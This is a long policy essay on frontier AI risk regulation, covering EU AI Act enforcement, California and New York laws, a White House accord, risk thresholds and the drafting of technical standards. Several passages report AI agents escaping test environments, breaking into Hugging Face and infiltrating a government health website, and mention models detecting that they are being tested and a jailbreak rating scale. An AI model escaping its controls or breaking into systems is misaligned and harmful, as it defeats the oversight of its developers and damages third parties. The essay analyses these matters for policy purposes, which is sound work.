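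After releasing a model, a company that signs the code must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to it, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model is about as safe as one the company has already assessed. The company can't normally delay or block publication of the evaluators' findings for more than 30 business days. This is a limited version of the promise not to interfere, which SaferAI found in none of the twelve frameworks.

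Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed the whole code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI, which Soares calls X, signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta did not sign any of it. Meta must still comply with the Act, but it has to demonstrate compliance another way.

### What the AI Office has done so far

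The duties began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test models itself, order a company to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the limit, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. According to a summary of the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), a regulation on how the Commission tests models and conducts cases that may end in a fine took effect on August 10.

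The office sent its first requests for information on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026) by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers. The office asked more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. It asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, outside testing and how they monitor models after release.

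On November 6, the office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about models that had escaped from test environments, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (ECO, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told reporters that the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. She said that the companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. The office also asked how the companies had changed their risk assessments since the incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

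Both companies had replied by November 24. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission plans to open formal investigations in December or January, partly to decide whether the companies assessed the risks well enough. In early December, the Commission confirmed only that it was studying the replies. It has not fined anyone under these rules.

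An investigation would test the Act's scope. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply if a model escaped and affected the EU market. On that reading, the office could act on a poor assessment of testing risks only after the model had escaped. Signatories of the code, however, also promise to assess risks during development.

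The office has few people for this work. Agence Europe reported in 2026 that 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety. A panel of 60 independent experts advises it, and the Commission is building its own secure test environments, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Uuk describes an open letter from several campaign groups and researchers who want the EU to become better able to verify what companies report, because the most demanding duties still rest on companies' own declarations.

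The Commission is also funding its own risk models. The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77* put the budget at €9.08 million for six contracts, five of them on particular kinds of risk. The call for bids, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, covers workshops that produce "a risk model, risk scenarios, as well as corresponding thresholds". The thresholds are meant to guide further testing, and the call doesn't specify whether they should be numerical.

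FAR.AI leads the work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, with SecureBio and SaferAI as partners and GovAI as a subcontractor. The project is due to run for three years (*FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium*, 2026). If the project produces numerical models, the AI Office will be able to compare a company's estimate with one the company did not make. But SaferAI also grades companies' frameworks and has publicly urged the Commission to use its powers early, so a company that disliked the result could question its independence. The Commission would therefore do well to publish as much of the method as it safely can.

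### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, requires less analysis than the EU's code but more publication. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Its main duties fall on developers of such models with yearly revenue above $500 million, which Brookings estimates to be five to eight companies.

The law defines a *catastrophic risk* as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

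This leaves out much of the harm in SaferAI's risk models. If criminals used an AI model in 100 ransom attacks that cost $12 million each, the total would be $1.2 billion, but no single incident would come near the threshold. One enormous attack might also fall outside the definition if a gang closely directed the model, because the attack would have had human oversight. The EU's code has no such threshold, and it specifically includes help that makes it much easier for people to carry out large cyberattacks.

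A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must describe how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages risks from its own use of its models. The law doesn't require a risk model or set the thresholds. If the company makes a material change to its framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change. A company could therefore legally weaken a threshold, as long as it explained why.

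The company must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results when it releases a new model. It must also send summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use of its models to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless it makes them in good faith and they are reasonable at the time. Violations can lead to civil penalties.

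New York's lawmakers originally planned to require a "safety and security protocol" detailing tests and protections. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains that the final RAISE Act replaced the protocol with a published framework like California's. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*, the two states now require identical frameworks and define catastrophic risk the same way.

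The main difference for risk assessment may come from a new office in New York's Department of Financial Services. The office will have the power to make rules, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports, and will share enforcement with the state's Attorney General. It might use that power to require more detailed assessments, but it has not yet shown how it will interpret the law.

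Both states require a framework to describe how the company incorporates national and international standards and the industry's accepted best practices. California's law names no particular standard, so a company can choose which ones to discuss. The EU's code is similarly open, and its signatories may be able to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects. The European harmonised standards now in preparation are for high-risk systems, so they will not provide the specific standard that the code lacks.

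### Why a billion dollars is not a risk threshold

California's figures of 50 people and $1 billion only describe how bad an event has to be. A risk threshold would also have to specify how likely the event may be. The American aviation limit specifies both a kind of failure and its maximum rate.

SB 53 would impose the same duties on a company whose model has a 1% yearly chance of causing a $2 billion disaster as on one whose model has a 20% chance, and neither company would break the law simply by releasing its model. The expected losses are $20 million a year for the first model and $400 million for the second. Over ten years, the chance of at least one disaster is about 10% for the first and 89% for the second.

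Probability plays some part, because the risk has to be "foreseeable and material". A one-in-a-billion chance would presumably not be material. But the law doesn't specify whether a 1% chance is, or set a probability above which a risk is unacceptable.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump. Under the accord, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the controls work, have an outside auditor or evaluator check them too, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it creates no legal duties or penalties and puts no federal agency in charge.

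The companies met officials on December 3 and agreed to the dates listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By December 31, each is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for its internal controls, and will aim to have its board committee meet to review whether the company is keeping to the accord.

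An auditor could find that every control worked as intended and still not know whether the remaining risk was tolerable. If a company promised to review every alarm within 30 minutes, the auditor could check the logs to see whether it did. But to judge whether an AI model could do serious damage within those 30 minutes, the auditor would need a risk model, which the accord doesn't require. The accord also doesn't specify what auditors must test, so two auditors could reach the same verdict after doing very different amounts of work.

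Congress could make the government responsible for checking companies' risk assessments. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September 2026 to create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Department of Commerce. To check a risk assessment properly, such a board would need the power to test unreleased models and see the evidence behind a company's estimates. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation currently relies on companies to share their models and evidence voluntarily.

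### One estimate under two laws

A company about to release a model might estimate a 1% chance each year that the model will carry out a cyberattack on its own and destroy slightly more than $1 billion of property. The expected loss would be about $10 million a year.

Under the EU's code, a company has to show how it arrived at a risk estimate. It needs scenarios, a risk model and test results, and it must report its assumptions. It could write "unlikely" instead of a probability such as 1%, but the AI Office could ask for more information if it found the word too vague.

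The company needs more than the 1% estimate to decide whether it may release the model. It first has to check which capability tier the model has reached and whether the safeguards for that tier are in place. If it has also set itself a limit of 2%, it has to apply its safety margin before comparing the estimate with that limit. If the margin assumes that the true risk could be three times the estimate, the adjusted figure is 3%, which exceeds the limit, so the company has to add safeguards and assess the model again.

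The company also has to consider the overall risk. If each of the four risks it must assess had an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year would be nearly 4%. The company would have to justify accepting that as well. If the AI Office found the justification unconvincing, it could test the model itself, order changes or restrict sales.

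In California, the company would have to decide whether a 1% chance is material. If it is, the company must apply its published framework and include a summary of the assessment and its results in the report that accompanies the release. The law doesn't require it to publish the 1% figure. But if the company told the public that the risk was negligible while its staff estimated it at 1%, it could be making a misleading statement. The company would be free to release the model unless its own framework prohibits it.

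If the attack happened, the EU's code would normally give the company five days from learning that the model was involved to file a first report, or two days if the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The EU's five-day rule covers any serious cybersecurity breach, while California might not require a report for a smaller break-in that hurt nobody.

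### Should the law contain a number?

One argument for a legal limit on risk is that companies now choose their own. Under the EU's code, two companies that both estimate a 1% risk could make opposite decisions and both comply. A legislature that set the limit would be deciding how much danger the public should accept, and even some critics of the AI industry's risk assessments think society should make that decision. Companies also couldn't relax a legal limit when a competitor caught up.

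Only a government can limit the combined risk from all companies. If a government wanted to keep the yearly chance of a billion-dollar disaster at about 1%, and ten companies had similar models, it could allow each company a chance of roughly 0.1%. A company that looks only at its own models might reasonably accept 1%.

The main objection is that nobody can yet measure these probabilities well enough to enforce a limit. Even in SaferAI's ransom study, the human and AI estimates differed more than tenfold in places. If a company's experts put the risk at 0.3% and the regulator's put it at 3%, a court would have to choose between them with no record of similar disasters to help. Ten years without a disaster would also be poor evidence of low risk, because that would happen 90% of the time if the yearly risk were 1% and 35% of the time if it were 10%.

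A limit would also give companies a reason to make low estimates, and it could lead regulators to pay too little attention to risks that nobody can estimate. The EU's code invokes the *precautionary principle* for risks where the data do not yet allow a complete assessment, so companies can't ignore a risk because they lack data. A company that couldn't estimate the probability of losing control of its models would still have to set capability tiers and safeguards for that risk.

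These objections apply much more strongly to a limit that automatically bans a model than to a duty to estimate risk in numbers. Lawmakers could start with hacking, where there are records of past losses, and require companies to submit a range of probabilities and damages with their reasons. The AI Office could then see how much the companies' estimates differ and compare them with its own before anyone chose a limit.

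A first limit could also trigger an outside review instead of a ban, much as Koessler and colleagues suggest for companies' own thresholds. If a company's estimate were twice the true risk, the company would then lose some time and pay an auditor's fee, but it could still sell the model.

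## Who should write the technical standards

A law that requires companies to estimate risk in numbers, or to hire an outside reviewer, would leave many details open. Two companies could submit risk ranges that mean different things, and two reviewers could check different parts of the work. Legislators usually leave such details to technical standards, so the people who write the standards help decide how strict the law is. Formal standards bodies, AI companies and groups of governments have begun this work.

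### How a draft becomes a European standard

The European Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten topics under the AI Act, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. All ten concern high-risk systems rather than frontier models. A company that built a hiring tool on a frontier model would still have to assess the tool.

JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in 2021, drafts the standards. Its chair, Hallensleben, reports in *AI standards and guidelines for European organisations* (2025) that the committee has about 200 experts from around 25 countries, with more than 1,000 at national level. Commission officials attend the meetings and point out problems early, but they don't draft the standards themselves.

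Staff from a non-profit such as SaferAI can join the standards work by applying to their country's standards body. They might then argue that every risk estimate should come with a range. But the national bodies make the decisions, so SaferAI's staff would have to persuade their own delegation, which may include employees of AI companies, and then the delegations of other countries.

JTC 21's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026), numbered prEN 18228, is 71 pages long. In May 2026 it went to *enquiry*, the stage at which the national bodies comment and vote. They represent 34 countries, including non-EU countries such as Britain and Türkiye. JTC 21 must then address the comments, and publication is planned for March 30, 2027.

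The presumption of conformity would start only when the Commission cites the published standard in the Official Journal. After that, if the maker of a hiring tool followed the standard, an authority that thought the company had managed its risks badly would have to prove it. A company could instead comply in another way, but it would have to justify its own method. The presumption would apply only to the requirements of the Act that the standard is meant to cover, which are listed in an annex.

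### What the draft asks for

Under the draft, a company describes what its AI system is for and how people might foreseeably misuse it. It lists the hazards and how they could cause harm, estimates the risks, and compares them with its own criteria for acceptable risk. It then reduces the risks in a set order of preference, tests the system, and judges the remaining risk for each hazard and overall. It keeps the records in a risk management file and keeps collecting information after the system goes on sale.

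The draft requires the criteria to be objective but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", and it lets a company describe severity without a number. An acceptable risk is one that people accept "based on the current values of society", which leaves the company to work out what those values are. Khlaaf and Myers West object to companies both measuring risks and deciding which to accept, and they would probably object to the draft for the same reason.

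*Harm* has a narrower meaning in the draft than in most risk models for hacking. It covers injury to people's health and interference with their fundamental rights. Property damage counts only if it can lead to one of these. A ransom attack that cost a company $12 million would qualify if it closed a hospital or exposed private records, but the financial loss alone might not. SaferAI's models measure losses in dollars, so they would need extra steps before a company could use them to meet this standard.

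### Where existing standards don't fit

Several of the draft's definitions come from guides by ISO and IEC, the international standards bodies, and from their work on medical devices. A device such as an insulin pump has one purpose and a known kind of user, while a frontier model can do tasks as different as diagnosing a rash and searching a bank's software for flaws. Ziosi and colleagues point out that most existing standards for AI risk, including ISO/IEC 23894 and ISO/IEC 42001, predate general-purpose models and mainly address *narrow AI*, which does one kind of task.

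The first step in a risk assessment is to define the system and its use, which is difficult when several companies are involved. One company might train a model, a second might adapt it for medical questions, and a third might connect it to a hospital's records. Existing standards offer little guidance on where one company's risk assessment ends and the next one's begins. Ziosi and colleagues found no standard way even to list what each product depends on, so a failure where two products meet might be no company's responsibility.

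Choosing objectives is difficult for a similar reason. Standards usually make this an early planning task, but developers may not discover what a frontier model can do until much later. A company that planned to build an office assistant might find after training that the model is also good at hacking.

Some established methods also protect the organisation rather than the people it could harm. One technique in IEC 31010, a guide to risk assessment, estimates how much risk an organisation can bear without endangering its own stability. A company with $50 billion in reserves could survive paying $5 billion in compensation for a disaster, but that doesn't make the disaster tolerable for its victims. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which includes good outcomes as well as bad ones. Ziosi and colleagues prefer ISO/IEC Guide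 51, which is about harm to people, and the European draft takes its definition of risk from it.

Frontier companies have also departed from these standards by relying mostly on capability thresholds. Ziosi and colleagues argue that this makes safeguards harder to justify, because the safeguards no longer relate directly to a particular accident. Capability thresholds also work poorly for risks that a model's performance doesn't reveal, such as discrimination.

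Agreements between the standards bodies allow Europe to adopt an international standard instead of writing its own. But the Commission decided that the goals of ISO/IEC 42001, which covers how a company manages its AI work, did not match the Act's quality management requirements, so it requested a new standard.

The AI Act lets companies rely on the code of practice for frontier models until a harmonised standard is available. No such standard is on the Commission's list, and in September 2025 Hallensleben described JTC 21's standards as "currently distinct" from the code. Anyone who tried to turn the code into a standard would have to reconcile two meanings of "state of the art". The code uses it to mean the forefront of research, but the European draft uses it to mean generally accepted good practice, which need not include the latest research. Numerical risk models might therefore become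 compulsory under the code long before they did under the standard.

### The companies' own authority

AI companies know their models best and can change a testing rule within weeks. Standards they write are also likely to be practical, because their own engineers have to follow them. According to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already discussing a joint body when Anthropic's chief executive publicly called for coordinated testing and auditing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on September 15, 2026 that the work was under way.

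Later that month, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body by early 2027, without government oversight. Its provisional name is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. As of early December, the companies had not publicly confirmed a launch.

According to 李's summary of that report in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, the planned authority would support outside testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents, clarify how companies should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify independent auditors. Certifying auditors could help fill a gap in the White House Accord, which leaves the auditors' work undefined. But the companies under audit would then have a say in who was qualified to audit them.

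The working group had not decided whether the authority should test models itself or how it would divide the work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its members also disagreed about which developers the standards should cover. The standards would probably exclude Meta and many open-model developers at first, but might cover them later if their models became capable enough. The authority would define "capable enough", so three companies could end up deciding when their competitors had to follow the rules. Some people in the industry worry that this would shut out open-model developers, who might have no part in writing the standards.

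The planned standards authority for frontier AI is modelled on FINRA, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. A broker that FINRA expels loses its business, whereas a company that left the AI authority might lose only some of its reputation. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) notes that the plan's enforcement powers are still undefined and that Bill Gates called self-regulation insufficient for AI.

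According to the summary of The Information's report, the three companies originally sought a joint body with federal officials, but a draft executive order stalled after the heads of Meta and Nvidia publicly opposed it. The White House then told the companies to agree on standards among themselves first. OpenAI has since promised to build a voluntary effort "with or without government support". A future law could make membership in the authority compulsory and place it under public supervision. Until then, its standards would bind only companies that chose to follow them.

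### How an industry standard might score a jailbreak

The Frontier Model Forum, the industry association, has drafted a narrow standard for rating jailbreaks that help with hacking. A *jailbreak* is an unusual way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Companies rate the seriousness of jailbreaks differently, so the forum's Jailbreak Rating Framework offers a common scale. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the framework's four components, each scored from 0 to 3.

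| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing models or tools | About as capable as a model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can automate an attack with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Takes a lot of money, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

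The first two components measure severity and the other two measure likelihood. The framework adds the scores and converts the total into a rating from low to critical. Capability gain matters most and limits how far the other components can raise or lower the result.

These scores are *ordinal*, meaning they rank jailbreaks without measuring how far apart they are. A jailbreak with scores of 3, 2, 1 and 1 might give a skilled attacker an almost unrestricted model, while one with scores of 1, 1, 3 and 2 might give a little help to thousands of beginners. Both add up to 7. The first may rank higher because of the special role of capability gain, but the total doesn't measure how much damage to expect from either.

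Addition can also mislead, because risk depends on likelihood multiplied by severity. Adding scores is equivalent to multiplying only if every point stands for the same proportional increase. If each point meant a factor of ten, for example, a likelihood score of 2 and a severity score of 3 would combine correctly:

$$\log_{10}(100 \times 1{,}000) = 2 + 3 = 5$$

But the levels are descriptions, and a point may raise expected damage more in one component than in another. If a point for ease of discovery tripled the number of attackers while a point for capability gain multiplied the damage by 20, two jailbreaks with the same total score could differ nearly sevenfold in expected damage.

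The baseline for measuring capability gain also changes over time. A jailbreak scores 0 if attackers can get the same help elsewhere, so its score could fall from 3 to 0 as free models improve, even though it is still just as useful to a criminal. This is reasonable for a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a regulator tracking the ratings over several years might see them fall while the total risk rose.

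The forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the framework before then. Anthropic, a founding member of the forum, published its own draft scale in July with a similar moving baseline. Tom's Hardware found the two strikingly similar but could not confirm that Anthropic had helped write the forum's version.

### What governments could do together

An AI model trained in California can help someone in Brazil attack a company in Japan. Only governments can make companies follow a standard, and an agreement among governments would keep companies from moving to escape strict rules. On September 21, 2026, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for the United States to lead an international effort. A day later, 21 countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI.

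OpenAI's main concern is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems do more and more of the research needed to build their successors. According to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Urges US To Lead Global Safety Standards For Frontier AI*, the proposed standards could cover how to measure a model's abilities and its progress towards self-improvement, how people should supervise automated research, and how companies should report incidents. Common severity levels for incidents would immediately help companies that now face different definitions and deadlines in the EU and California.

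OpenAI suggests that governments work through existing networks of AI safety institutes and other technical bodies, with countries including Britain, Canada, France, India, Japan and South Korea. Before anyone makes a test compulsory, institutes that already test models could usefully run it on the same model and see whether they get the same result.

Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reports OpenAI's hope for "shared definitions of high-quality evidence" and agreed baselines for safeguards. These are close to what a regulator would need to judge a case like Astra's. But OpenAI also said the standards would not automatically create licences, compulsory reviews before release or a need for approval. Governments could therefore agree on what counts as good evidence and still have no power to stop a company that lacks it.

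China was not among the countries that NDTV Profit listed, and a standard without China would miss many of the most capable open models. Scientists have found it easier to work across this divide. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) presents the results of a meeting in May with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff from Alibaba, Huawei and Tsinghua University as well as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

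The consensus is mostly a list of research that its contributors consider urgent, and is "not a policy document". The contributors spoke for themselves, not for their employers or governments. The consensus also calls for "robust standards", because developers could have prevented many recent AI incidents with existing methods they had not adopted. People from rival countries may agree more readily on research than on rules, since research priorities don't require anyone to delay a product. The contributors' agreement is therefore a starting point for a standard, but weak evidence that governments would sign one.

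Australia announced in November that it would write its own compulsory standards for frontier AI rather than wait for an international agreement. The announcement came after OpenAI's agents infiltrated a government health website. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) explains that companies would have to control security risks, allow independent evaluation and report incidents quickly, and that a new regulator could impose significant penalties. The government has not yet published draft legislation, a start date or a definition of which models it would cover. If other countries also write their own standards, companies may become keener on a common one.

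### Is consensus worth the wait?

The European draft reached the enquiry stage almost 15 months late. If it comes out in March 2027 as planned, more than two and a half years will have passed since the AI Act became final. Hallensleben attributes the delay to JTC 21's need to reconcile security specialists with safety engineers, large companies with small ones, and industry with civil society. He also complains that some participants put their own interests ahead of a timely agreement.

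He still thinks a committee produces consensus as well as a document. A small firm that had a chance to object to a requirement may be readier to accept it, and a court may take a standard more seriously if companies and consumer groups both agreed to it. The companies' planned authority could move faster partly because it would have fewer people to persuade, but the people it left out might reject the result.

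The EU's code of practice took less than a year. Many groups commented on the drafts, but the AI Office ran the process and had the final decision, so no delegation could hold it up. This suggests that much of the delay at JTC 21 comes from needing national bodies to agree rather than from the difficulty of the subject. The comparison is imperfect because JTC 21 is writing a set of standards that must fit together and cover every type of AI.

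A standard could also separate the parts that change slowly from those that change quickly. JTC 21 might require a company to test for dangerous hacking abilities with a current benchmark, while a government institute kept the list of benchmarks up to date. The company would always know its duty, and a 34-country enquiry would not have to be repeated each time a model got full marks on a benchmark. But the institute would gain a lot of power, since a harder benchmark could change which products needed further safeguards.

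### Who gets a seat

The European Ombudsman, who investigates how EU institutions do their work, is conducting an inquiry into industry influence and secrecy in the committees. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, so the Ombudsman can press the Commission to supervise them better but can't change a draft standard. The inquiry does not prove that companies have weakened a standard. The best public evidence that people try is from Hallensleben, whose slides list "attempts to re-negotiate the AI Act through standards" among the risks that JTC 21 has to manage. The slides do not identify who made the attempts. The Commission is meant to catch any that succeed when it reviews standards before citing them in the Official Journal.

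Outsiders have trouble checking the European draft for themselves. Its catalogue entry includes the contents page and many of the definitions for free, but the full text must be paid for. Anyone who wanted to know exactly how a company should set its criteria for acceptable risk would have to buy the document or know someone on the committee.

Money also affects who can take part, because the work can mean years of meetings. The Commission funds some experts through a programme called StandICT, which has given more than €7 million to over 900 people, or roughly €8,000 each. That is enough for travel and some weeks of work, but not for a full-time post. Large companies can afford to take part in many groups at once. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists the company's work with the ISO/IEC committee on AI, a consortium led by NIST, and the Frontier Model Forum, among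 others.

A few people from outside the companies are also involved in several of these efforts. Hallensleben and two SaferAI staff members contributed to the Singapore Consensus, and the heads of the Frontier Model Forum and the Future of Life Institute sat on its steering committee. This overlap helps ideas spread, but it also means that if several bodies recommend the same thing, a regulator shouldn't assume they reached that conclusion independently.

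Keeping AI companies out would not work, because developers know things that a standards committee needs, such as how a model's abilities change during training. Ziosi and colleagues list who is best placed to solve each open problem in risk management. For the planning stage, they name AI developers for nine of the ten problems and standards bodies for four. A committee could take developers' evidence without giving them a majority of the votes, and could publish who proposed each change to a draft.

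### Writing a standard before the methods settle

A standard that prescribed a particular risk model today would probably prescribe the wrong one, because estimates still vary widely and benchmarks quickly become obsolete. If JTC 21 had built its draft around Cybench in 2024, the standard would soon require a test on which the best models can no longer be distinguished.

Waiting for agreement on everything would be a mistake too. Ziosi and colleagues classify open problems by cause. Of the ten in the planning stage, they attribute five to a poor fit with established risk management, five to poor implementation, and none to a lack of scientific consensus. Standards writers could work on all ten now. However, science matters least in planning, and the disagreements over how to estimate probabilities arise later in the process.

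Some subjects are also more ready for standards than others. Casper and Mindermann report that the science of keeping child sexual abuse material out of training data is comparatively mature, and that the main obstacles are standardisation and adoption. Giving an AI agent only the access it needs is another well-understood precaution. A standard could require both today. By contrast, researchers still need tests that work when a model can detect that it is being tested. A standard could not yet require such tests, but it could require companies to report signs that a model recognised a test.

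A standard for risk models could start by requiring each company to record the scenarios it considered, the source of each estimate, the range around it, and which inputs it treated as independent. The European draft's risk management file could hold this record without forcing every company to use the same calculation. Results from different companies would still be hard to compare, because a low estimate could come from a safer AI model or a more optimistic method.

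A shared practice case would help to separate differences in companies' AI models from differences in how they estimate risk. A standards body could publish the facts of one imaginary ransom attack, including what the AI model can do and how well the victims defend themselves, and ask every company to estimate the yearly damage. If the answers ranged from $50 million to $500 million, the companies' own AI models could not explain the difference, since every company would have assessed the same one. The body could then ask which assumptions caused the gap, which would give it some evidence about which parts of the method were ready to become a requirement.
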